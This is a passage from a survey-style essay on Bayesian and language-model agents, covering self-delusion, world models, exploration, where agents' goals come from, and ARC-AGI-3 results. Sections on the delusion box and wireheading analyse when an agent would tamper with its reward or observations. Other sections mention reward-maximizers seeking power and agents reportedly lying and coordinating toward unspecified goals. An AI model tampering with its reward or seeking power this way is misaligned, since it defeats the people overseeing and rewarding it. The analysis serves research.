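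The big-world argument is therefore an objection to hypotheses that leave no room for change, not to Bayesian updating. But it also rules out the grain-of-truth assumption, on which the strongest guarantees for Bayesian agents depend. The remaining bound concerns prediction and is only as good as the agent's best hypothesis. A finite agent must also decide which hypotheses to store and how much computation to use on each, and making those decisions by full Bayesian planning would take even more computation.

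## Whether better prediction leads to better action

The guarantee that still holds for a finite Bayesian agent limits its prediction errors but not how much reward it misses. An agent that can foresee the results of its actions should choose better ones, and often does. But a predictor that was accurate when it only observed can become inaccurate once it starts to act, and an agent can choose badly even when its predictions are accurate.

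### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Suppose an expert who has looked inside opens the box with the prize 90 percent of the time, and a model learns to imitate the expert from recordings. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had seen. The model predicts well. When the expert reaches for the left box, the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the prize being there.

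Now the model takes the expert's place. It can't see inside the boxes, and the expert opened each of them equally often, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks the left box and then treats its own pick as it would have treated the expert's. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize on the left | left picked) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The model's confidence has risen from 50 to 90 percent without any new evidence, and it would have been just as high for the right box. In the original version, the expert never errs, so the model's confidence rises to 100 percent. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

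The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize influenced it. Nothing about the boxes influenced the model's choice. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which statisticians write as do(a). The model then leaves the probability of its action out of the update:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Here θ is the location of the prize, a is the action, o is what the model finds, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The model's confidence stays at 50 percent until it opens the box, because it can learn from the effects of an action but not from having chosen that action. AIXI's hypotheses already work this way, since they take actions as inputs and don't predict them. The agent that played against its own twin could treat its choice as evidence of the twin's choice, because one program produced both. Here, nothing links the model's random pick to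 the prize.

Self-delusion can also stop a model from learning from failure. In another example, a slot machine has five arms, and the best one pays 75 percent of the time while the others pay 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other, by 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds should fall to a third. Together the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident that a bad arm is the best each time it fails. Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 rounds with each kind of model. Two of the three deluded models settled on a wrong arm. The models that treated their pulls as interventions, which amounts to Thompson sampling, chose the best arm in 14 of the last 15 rounds.

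A language model's earlier words in a conversation are its own actions, but it treats them as evidence, much as it would treat the words of a person who might have information it lacks. The resulting error is small if the user's messages supply the information the model needs, and it disappears if the people in the training data had no information hidden from the model. Training can also remove the error, but recordings of an expert are not enough. The model has to choose actions itself, and the expert then has to show what the right choice would have been at that point. In 2021 nobody had a general way to do this when the expert was unavailable.

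*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes another way for accurate predictions to mislead an agent. If most people in the recorded data followed a good action with bad ones, the model correctly predicts a poor result after that action. An agent relying on this prediction avoids the action, even if it would have followed it with good ones. AIQI made the same mistake when it learned about the slide from a child.

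### Why a versatile agent must contain a world model

A world model predicts what will follow each possible action. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a useful one must predict both which observations tend to occur together and how the environment changes when the agent intervenes. A model that predicts a prize behind 90 percent of its own picks does not meet this requirement.

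In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an intelligent agent can do without such a model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that can pursue enough different goals must have learned one. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to see the current state and to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. Its policy then fixes the probability p of each transition in the environment to within

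√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices between two ways of meeting a goal. Suppose a button starts a machine 70 percent of the time, and the agent will press it 100 times. The agent can pull a red lever first and succeed if the button works at most k times, or pull a blue lever first and succeed if it works more than k times. A perfect agent pulls the blue lever when k is 69 or less and the red one when k is 70 or more. An observer can therefore infer the 70 percent from the value of k at which the agent switches levers, without looking inside the agent.

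With a failure rate of 10 percent and goals of 101 subgoals, the error for this button is at most 0.07. With two subgoals the bound rises to 0.68, which barely constrains the error. The bound is also loose for rare events. If the button explodes once in a thousand presses, the error for that outcome can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore be competent at long tasks and still have learned little about a rare disaster.

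An agent that only has to reach its goal at the next step needs no world model. Richens and colleagues proved that the size of any transition probability can't be inferred from even a perfect policy for such goals. They tested their method for recovering a world model on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the recovered model's average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

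*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes and to agents that act partly at random. The theorem applies to a random agent only if the agent's failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the levers by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the button.

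The theorem shows that an agent needs a world model to pursue varied goals, but a world model is not enough. The agent's policy must contain the information in such a model, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Even with a perfect model, an agent has to work out which actions lead to its goal, and this can be the harder part, as it is in Go. AIQI has no model of its environment, but it doesn't contradict the theorem because it pursues a single reward rather than any goal it is given.

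### Teaching agents to predict

If capable agents must contain world models, training an agent to predict its environment might make it more capable. Several groups reported such improvements in 2026. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the improvement comes from learning correct predictions. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with about 7 billion parameters, and ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin.

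The study compared an untrained model with three trained ones. The first practiced predicting what it would observe after an action and received a reward when its prediction was close to the actual observation. The second trained the same way, but its targets were real observations from unrelated moments in the game. The third received rewards at random, regardless of its predictions. None of the three received rewards for completing household tasks.

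| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts | Same, without a list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 70.8% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 74.1% |

In the first three columns of results, the game listed the actions available at each step. Mismatched targets cut prediction accuracy by more than half but lowered the success rate per attempt by less than 3 points. Correct targets therefore account for about a tenth of the gain over the untrained model, and even that may be chance, since success varied by about 2 points between runs in an earlier study of the same method. Random rewards alone produced nearly three quarters of the gain. When the model had to write its actions without a list,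 the version with correct targets solved the fewest tasks of the three.

Part of the explanation may be that the untrained model made many basic mistakes. It carried out no action on 63 percent of its steps, for example because it had written an invalid command, and it spent a quarter of its steps going round in circles. All three kinds of training sharply reduced both problems, and a model can avoid them without knowing what an action will lead to. These measurements do not explain why random rewards had that effect.

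The reward for each prediction still mattered somewhat. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the model's predictions for the same situation, success per attempt fell from 37.3 to 28.4 percent with true targets. With mismatched targets, it fell from 34.6 to 31.7 percent, although prediction accuracy rose from 27 to 50 percent. Results were similar in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, but success was below 2 percent under every condition. Random rewards raised the share of web-browsing tasks that a related model solved within 64 attempts from 34.8 to 39.8 percent.

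These results count against the claim that better prediction caused the improvement. They do not show that prediction is useless to an agent that also learns from succeeding at its tasks. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, studied that case at Microsoft Research with agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such an agent earns a reward if its finished work passes a test, and it never has to predict the terminal's replies. With their 8-billion-parameter model, often fewer than 15 percent of attempts succeeded, so most attempts taught it little. ECHO adds a second objective, which is to predict the text that the terminal returns after each command:

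total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + 0.05 × log loss on the terminal's output

A failed attempt then also teaches the agent something, because the terminal replied to its commands.

On 100 held-out tasks, reinforcement learning alone raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 34.2 to 54.9 percent while the model's predictions of terminal output barely improved, so better action did not require much better prediction. Adding the prediction objective raised success further, to 63.7 percent, and cut the log loss on these tasks from 0.29 to 0.07 per token. On TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public test with 445 attempts per model, adding the objective raised the number of successes from 12 to 23 (2.70 to 5.17 percent) for Qwen3-8B and from 23 to 48 (5.17 to 10.79 percent) for a model with 14 billion parameters. A third model, which had already learned from 15,000 expert demonstrations, gained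 only one success.

ECHO is better evidence that prediction helps than a comparison with an untrained model, because both versions learned from the same kind of reward. But Shrivastava and colleagues did not test a version with mismatched terminal output, so some of the benefit might come from the extra training signal rather than its content. They also tried continuing training with the prediction objective alone. At best, success rose by 10 points on Python scripting tasks, but fell by 4 points on more varied terminal tasks. They suspect the results differ because a script's error message points more directly to the next useful action.

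Raising the weight on prediction from 0.05 to 0.2 made some agents collapse into behavior whose output was predictable but useless. This resembles the dark-room problem for active inference.

### Having a model and using it

Both of these studies concern learning a model. To test how well agents use a model without also testing how well they learn one, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment, so the agents did not have to learn to predict it. In games and simulated robot tasks, an agent could try an action in the copy and see the result before deciding what to do in the real environment.

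Most of the nine models did worse on average with the copy than without it. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Some agents used the copy in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and others misread or ignored what it showed. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the failures to how the agents decided when to simulate, interpreted the result and acted on it. So in their setting a better world model could not have helped, and the agents needed to make better use of the one they had.

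Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same weakness inside a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid that it could see in full. They trained probes (small classifiers) to read the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action under those beliefs minus the expected value of the action the model took.

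Suppose the agent is 80 percent sure that it is in a corridor where going right is worth 1 and going up is worth 0. Otherwise, it is in a corridor where these values are reversed. Going right has an expected value of 0.8 and going up 0.2. If the agent goes up, the gap between the two is 0.6, which is the expected value it loses by acting against its own beliefs. If it knew its true position first, it could always get 1, so lacking that knowledge loses it another 0.2 even when it goes right.

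Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Its actions fit its beliefs better after reasoning, even though it had become less certain about the grid. The entropy of its decoded beliefs, a measure of uncertainty, rose from 1.494 to 2.085, and the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 changes in the model's preferred move during reasoning, and only 14 of them coincided with a change in whether its reported beliefs were correct.

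The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The inferred values predicted only 29 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, while random guessing among four directions would predict 25 percent. Okcu and colleagues fitted these values separately before and after reasoning, so a change in scale may also explain part of the fall in the gap. A probe can detect only information contained in the activations it reads. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that reasoning shifts this model's activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding its next move. The model may therefore have retained equally accurate information about its position, but with less of it in the activations for the last few words of its reasoning.

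Some bad moves come from odd preferences, not from false beliefs or from failing to act on true ones. The model succeeded in every run in which it needed a key to open a door. But when Arghal and colleagues gave it two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

### Failing to explore

Predictions from past data don't help much if the agent never tries the best option. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with slot machines and three sizes of Gemma2, a Google language model. Given ten arms and 50 pulls, the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only 65 percent of the arms on average. They usually settled on the best of the first few and tried almost no new arms after the tenth pull. With 20 arms, the largest versions tried 45 percent.

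Schmied and colleagues then asked the 27-billion-parameter version to follow a standard method called the upper confidence bound. The method scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for arms the agent has seldom pulled, and then pulls the arm with the highest score. The model identified the right arm in 87 percent of its written calculations. In those cases, it pulled that arm only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pulled the best of the arms it had already tried. When the experimenters made it try every arm at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method, so it could use information about the arms once it had tried them.

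AIXI stops exploring when it judges that another test isn't worthwhile, whereas Gemma2 had just calculated that the test was worthwhile and did something else. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found a similar weakness in tasks where a model can make a limited number of queries. Simple programs that explored first and then used the best option they had found beat the language models on every task and at every query limit. When searching for the highest point of a function, Qwen2.5-7B often settled early on a minor peak and made most of its remaining queries nearby.

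### How far results from small models carry over

The arguments about self-delusion and world models do not depend on an agent's size, but the experimental results do. Apart from the simulation study, which included some larger models, the experiments with reported model sizes used models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. None of the experiments tested the leading models of late 2026.

Some weaknesses shrink as models get larger. When an action appeared many times in the history, the smallest Gemma2 model chose it again 96 percent of the time, regardless of its reward, while the largest did so 14 percent of the time. The largest was still greedy, and Schmied and colleagues expected even larger models, which they had not tested, to be greedy too. Arghal and colleagues report that frontier models also did poorly in grids they could only partly see, often retracing their steps. In the simulation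 study, by contrast, only the GPT-5 models did not get worse.

The result for random rewards seems the least likely to carry over fully to stronger models. A model that rarely writes invalid commands or gets stuck in loops has less to gain from training that fixes those problems, so correct predictions could account for a larger share of any remaining improvement. Repeating the test with mismatched observations on a stronger model would show whether they do.

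Training also matters apart from size. Giving the smallest Gemma2 a bonus of 1 for trying each new arm during reinforcement learning raised the share of arms it tried from about 50 to 70 percent. Training the same model to imitate the upper-confidence method brought its results close to that method's. Self-delusion did not interfere with the imitation, because the method bases its choices only on past pulls and rewards, which the model could also see. The smallest model's greediness therefore came largely from its training, and developers who train larger models to act can correct it the same way.

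## Where a Bayesian agent's goals come from

The smallest Gemma2 model tried more arms once researchers rewarded it for doing so. It had no new evidence that exploring was worthwhile, only a new reward. A Bayesian agent's goals are separate from its evidence in the same way. The agent picks the policy π with the highest expected utility,

Σ(h) P(h | π) × u(h)

where h is a possible history, P(h | π) is its probability under that policy, and u(h) measures how good it is. Bayes' rule revises P as observations come in and leaves u alone. The agents that Aslanides and colleagues programmed to seek information, for example, differ from their standard Bayesian agent only in u. Something other than Bayes' rule has to supply u, and the proposals differ in how much they leave for people to do while the agent is running.

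### Reward from outside and the delusion box

In AIXI, u is the total reward, and the agent receives rewards along with its observations. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objects that some "teacher" has to provide them, so AIXI is not "a fully autonomous agent". The mouse in the pantry is more autonomous by this standard, because its hunger comes from its own body.

An agent may also be able to fake a reward that arrives as an input. Suppose an agent heats a greenhouse and receives a reward of 1 whenever the thermometer reads 20 degrees. It could run the heater or tamper with the thermometer. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model tampering as a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the rest of the world that runs any program the agent gives it and can rewrite the agent's observations before they reach it.

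Let P be the probability that the agent has such a box, by its own estimate, and let r be the average reward it could earn honestly if it does. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and about 91 percent if it earns 0.9. When the agent does this, it is correctly pursuing its goal, which is the reward, and a warm greenhouse is only a means of getting it.

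A goal-seeking agent does no better if its goal is to make a certain observation, such as the view from a mountain top. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step the agent takes to get there. If the climb takes ten steps and the box can produce the view in one, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/512. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly, programs the box to show something monotonous. Both agents stop observing the real world because they have to replace their observations, while the reward-seeker only has to overwrite its reward. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

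Ring and Orseau support these claims with informal arguments rather than full proofs. They also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, so it can lose reward only if something changes its program. In a simple case where the agent knows its environment, it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

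### Caring about the world instead of the input

Wireheading is when an agent manipulates its own reward signal. To prevent it, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility over the agent's model of the world instead of its inputs. Suppose an agent heats a greenhouse and can either run the heater or jam the thermometer. Running the heater gives a 0.9 probability of the right reading and the same probability of a warm greenhouse. Jamming the thermometer guarantees the right reading, but the greenhouse is warm with probability 0.3. An agent that wants the right reading will therefore jam the thermometer. If it wants a warm greenhouse instead, it will run the heater, because its model takes into account that a jammed thermometer's reading is not evidence of warmth.

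This remedy depends on the agent having an accurate model. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* treats such a mistake as a simpler and more basic failure than wireheading. The remedy is also harder to apply to AIXI, because AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print observations, and nothing in them marks which part of the computation represents the greenhouse.

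*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider range of goals, partly because an agent that maximizes reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, however they administered the reward. The extended agent can maximize any continuous utility function over whole histories, such as discounted reward. A utility function is continuous if the first n steps of a history determine the history's utility ever more precisely as n grows.

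A goal that fails the condition may have no best policy. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Collecting it one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

A utility function over histories resists the delusion box only if it scores a history by what it indicates about the world, including whether the agent has tampered with its inputs. Being free to choose the function is not enough, because a history contains only actions and observations. For example, a utility function could assign high value to seeing the view from a mountain top, which the box can fake.

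### Death or ignorance

A utility function over histories must also assign values to histories that end. Because some programs in the universal prior stop printing, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting it as ignorance, where the hypotheses stop making predictions but the world goes on. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability and values each policy by how well it does under the worst one.

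In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a one-half chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts for 2^(−t) of its size. Always playing safe is worth 1 on either reading. Always taking the risk is worth

death: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

ignorance: 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 4/3

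On the death reading, the agent receives a reward of 2 per step only while it survives, so it should play safe. On the ignorance reading, it is guaranteed at least 1 per step, the lowest reward in this environment, and gets an extra 1 for as long as the predictions last, so it should take the risk.

The two readings agree if rewards are never negative and can be zero, as is usual for AIXI. The worst case is then zero reward forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

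Under the death reading, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative, as Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally changes no decision, but here it can, because death always counts as 0. An agent that expects 0.8 per step prefers to live, but after the subtraction it expects −0.2 and prefers to die.

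An AIXI agent that survives also becomes more confident that it was never in danger. Suppose it compares an environment with a 10 percent chance of death at each step to an otherwise identical safe one. After it survives 20 steps, the odds in favor of the dangerous environment have fallen to about 12 percent of their original value. Only the agent's death could have raised these odds, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

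### Drives that need no reward

Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent has no teacher, because its utility depends only on what it learns. In the version for noisy environments, utility is information gain, which also guides Inq's exploration. On the two-armed slot machine, the first pull of arm B shows whether B pays 1 or 0, which gives the agent one bit of information. After that, neither arm provides new information, so both have equal utility, even if B pays 1.

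According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), knowledge-seeking agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. AIXI fails that standard, but the comparison is uneven because the knowledge-seeker's value counts information instead of reward. Orseau et al. show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the version for noisy environments learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take. It also avoids inescapable traps, which would leave it little to learn. Because it values information, it might leave food in a freezer during a power failure to find out how long the food takes to spoil.

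Empowerment is a drive for control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because a corkscrew gives them more options. Formally, an agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions A to what it later senses, S:

max over P(A) of I(A; S)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that S reveals about A. When actions have deterministic effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose a robot can sense its position and either stay still or move one tile in any of four directions. In the middle of a room it can end up on any of five tiles, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits. In a corner it has only three options, which gives 1.6 bits, and if it cannot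 move, its empowerment is zero. A robot driven only by empowerment would leave the corner, but once in the middle it would have no reason to use its options.

Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as death, so the empowerment drive gives an agent a reason to stay alive. They did not design it for exploration, since it ranks situations only once the agent knows what its actions do there. The ranking also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) notes that varying the length of the action sequences and the delay before sensing yields several existing descriptions of control in dynamical systems.

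*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* argues that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. It equates an estimate of empowerment with the true empowerment minus the divergence between the optimal policy and Self-AIXI's model of itself. As Self-AIXI approaches optimal behavior, the divergence shrinks and the estimate rises. This makes the estimate more accurate without giving the agent more control. If AIXI knew that one room had a single lever that gave a reward of 1 and another had ten levers that gave no reward, it would choose the first room. It would seek more control only where it expected control to bring reward.

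A designer still has to choose the drive, just as someone has to choose the preferred observations in active inference.

### Treating the goal as unknown

An agent can also start out uncertain about its goal. Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent, called a value learner, in 2011. It has a set of candidate utility functions and updates their probabilities from evidence about what people want. It scores a history h by

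Σ(U) P(U | h) × U(h)

Suppose a house-sitting robot finds half-thawed food and estimates a 70 percent chance that the owner would want it thrown out rather than kept. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and phoning the owner first subtracts 0.1. Throwing the food out has an expected value of 0.7 and phoning first has a value of 0.9, so the robot should phone. If the estimate were 95 percent, it should throw the food out without asking. This comes closer to flexible goal pursuit than curiosity or empowerment does, because the robot works towards a goal that nobody has stated.

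The robot uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs about goals, but its designers still have to tell it to serve the owner's preferences and give it a rule that links behavior to preferences. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behavior assumed to be optimal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, warn that mistakes in inferring goals can lead to unwanted results.

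Suppose the owner has left the freezer door open, and the robot's prior probability that the owner would want that was 1 percent. If the robot assumes that the owner forgets to shut the door one time in 10,000, it becomes 99 percent sure that the owner wants the door open. If it assumes one time in 20, it becomes only 17 percent sure. The robot could try to learn the error rate too, but an open door looks the same whether the owner wanted it open or forgot to shut it. A value learner also cannot adopt a goal outside its set of candidates, so value learning is only a partial answer to Deutsch's point that people can reject the values they started with.

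### Whether a goal can be added to a finished model

These proposals mostly assume that an agent can first describe the world and then attach a goal to the description. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) connects this assumption with Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", and proposes that goals and descriptions develop together. In this theory, a goal ranks possible courses of experience, and courses that it ranks equally belong to the same state. Someone who wants only to reach the park can treat six routes there as one state. If she also wants coffee, and only some routes pass a café, the routes split into two states.

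Molinaro and Collins review experiments that give this idea some support. In one, monkeys judged either the color or the motion of the same dots, and activity in their prefrontal cortex depended on which judgment they had to make. In another, people judged whether a blended image contained more of a face or more of a scene. They earned money for accuracy, plus a bonus whenever one particular category was correct, regardless of their answer. Their answers and brain activity still shifted towards the category with the bonus, whereas a Bayesian agent's beliefs about the image would not depend on the bonus.

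The experiments show that goals affect what brains represent, but they do not show that a model independent of any goal is impossible. AIXI keeps its whole history, so it could head for the park today and look for coffee tomorrow. The argument is stronger for a finite agent, which has to discard information. If it has stored the six routes as a single state, it can't work out later which of them pass the café, so it has to learn more when its goal changes to coffee. An agent that must serve many goals has to keep more of this information, as Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models implies, so its model depends less on any one goal.

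Amir and colleagues also ask how an agent could choose its own goals. If goals determine what an agent values, choosing goals by those values is circular, and appealing to higher-order preferences only raises the question of where those preferences come from. They suggest that a goal is suitable if a series of small changes in policy can take the agent to any of the states the goal creates. Early in a chess game, for example, controlling the center is a more useful goal than checkmate, because players can usually plan only a few moves ahead.

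An agent indifferent to everything passes this test, because it has only one state and is always in it. Amir and colleagues therefore also consider how finely a goal distinguishes between states, but deciding how much weight to give this again requires a preference. Molinaro and Collins accept some circularity in human goal selection and suggest it may help explain habits and addiction. People often adopt goals from others and tend to return to tasks they have succeeded at.

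An agent can also acquire goals that nobody chose. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio wrote that agents in recent incidents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". He points to the imitation of human writing and to training that rewards language models for pleasing human raters, who never spell out exactly what they want. Unlike AIXI, these models receive no reward once training ends, but they behave as if rewards were still coming.

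## How current agents do when the goal is not stated

A value learner can watch people to find out what they want, but someone who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions sees only moving shapes and an occasional sign of success or failure. Researchers use such games to test whether an agent can find the goal for itself. The methods of the successful agents also help test the Bayesian approach, because they show how far these agents weigh hypotheses, model the world and plan.

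### Game players that update by Bayes' rule

In 2021 Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described an agent that does all three. Its theory of a game covers the objects, what happens when they interact and how the game ends. According to *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), this approach needs about as little experience as people do, while networks that learn by trial and error need millions of steps.

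Colas and colleagues extended the approach to an agent that also learns from written advice. The weight of a theory T, given experience E and a message L, is

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The prior, P(T), favors theories with few rules. To estimate P(E | T), the agent simulates its own actions under the theory 20 times and counts how often the events it observed occur. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed T would write the message L. For example, a warning that yellow is deadly adds weight to theories in which yellow kills.

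A game with five kinds of object allows more than 10^20 theories, so the agent keeps only 20 at a time. It duplicates the ones that fit well, drops the ones that fit badly and tries changing single rules. The theories are in the same language the designers used to write the games, so the agent has a grain of truth from the start. This helps explain why it learns quickly.

To decide what to try next, the agent scores the collisions it could cause between objects. A collision scores higher if it is expected to help win the game, and also if the 20 theories predict different results. The agent learns little from touching a green square if all 20 predict that nothing will happen, but a lot if half predict a point and half predict death.

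However, the agent plans with its likeliest theory alone. Suppose one theory, with 60 percent of the weight, gives 1 point for touching a yellow square, and another, with 40 percent, takes away 10. The average is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so a Bayes-optimal agent with nothing to gain from the information would stay away. An agent that plans with the likelier theory expects a point and touches the square. Even this explicitly Bayesian player uses its full set of weights to decide what to learn, but not to weigh risks as AIXI would.

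### Games without rules or goals

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released a much broader test. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

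The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers used a test resembling Kolmogorov complexity to check that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

About 500 members of the public played the games before the release. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people and AI systems received the same information, and that at least two people beat each game in the final set. The designers revised or removed games that were too hard, which is partly why people can solve all the games that remain.

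The score rewards using few actions. For each level l, let h be the number of actions a typical first-time player needed and a the number the agent used. The score for a game is

Σ(completed l) l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) / Σ(all l) l

and it cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29 percent. One that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as people scores only 25 percent. Wasted experiments are therefore expensive, while thinking is free, because the score ignores any computation between moves.

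### From under 1 percent to 100 percent in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. In one common failure, a model correctly identified an action's local effect but built a false theory of the whole game around it. In others, it mistook the game for a familiar one, or finished a level without learning anything that helped on the next.

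Scores then rose quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December figures, which the foundation released on December 4.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
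| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The last two columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

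The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six levels of reasoning effort. At the low setting, it scored 17.5 percent with notes alone and 98.0 percent with its reasoning preserved. When reasoning was preserved, no setting scored below 96.7 percent, so memory mattered far more than reasoning effort.

Bayesian theory suggests why memory matters so much. An exact posterior contains everything in the history that bears on future predictions, so a learner that keeps it can forget the observations. Notes are a much poorer summary. If they record the agent's current favorite hypothesis but omit those that earlier tests refuted, the agent may use actions to refute them again. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a December competition entry that addresses this problem by keeping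 files of both confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. The agent scored 75.56 percent running on one graphics card without internet access.

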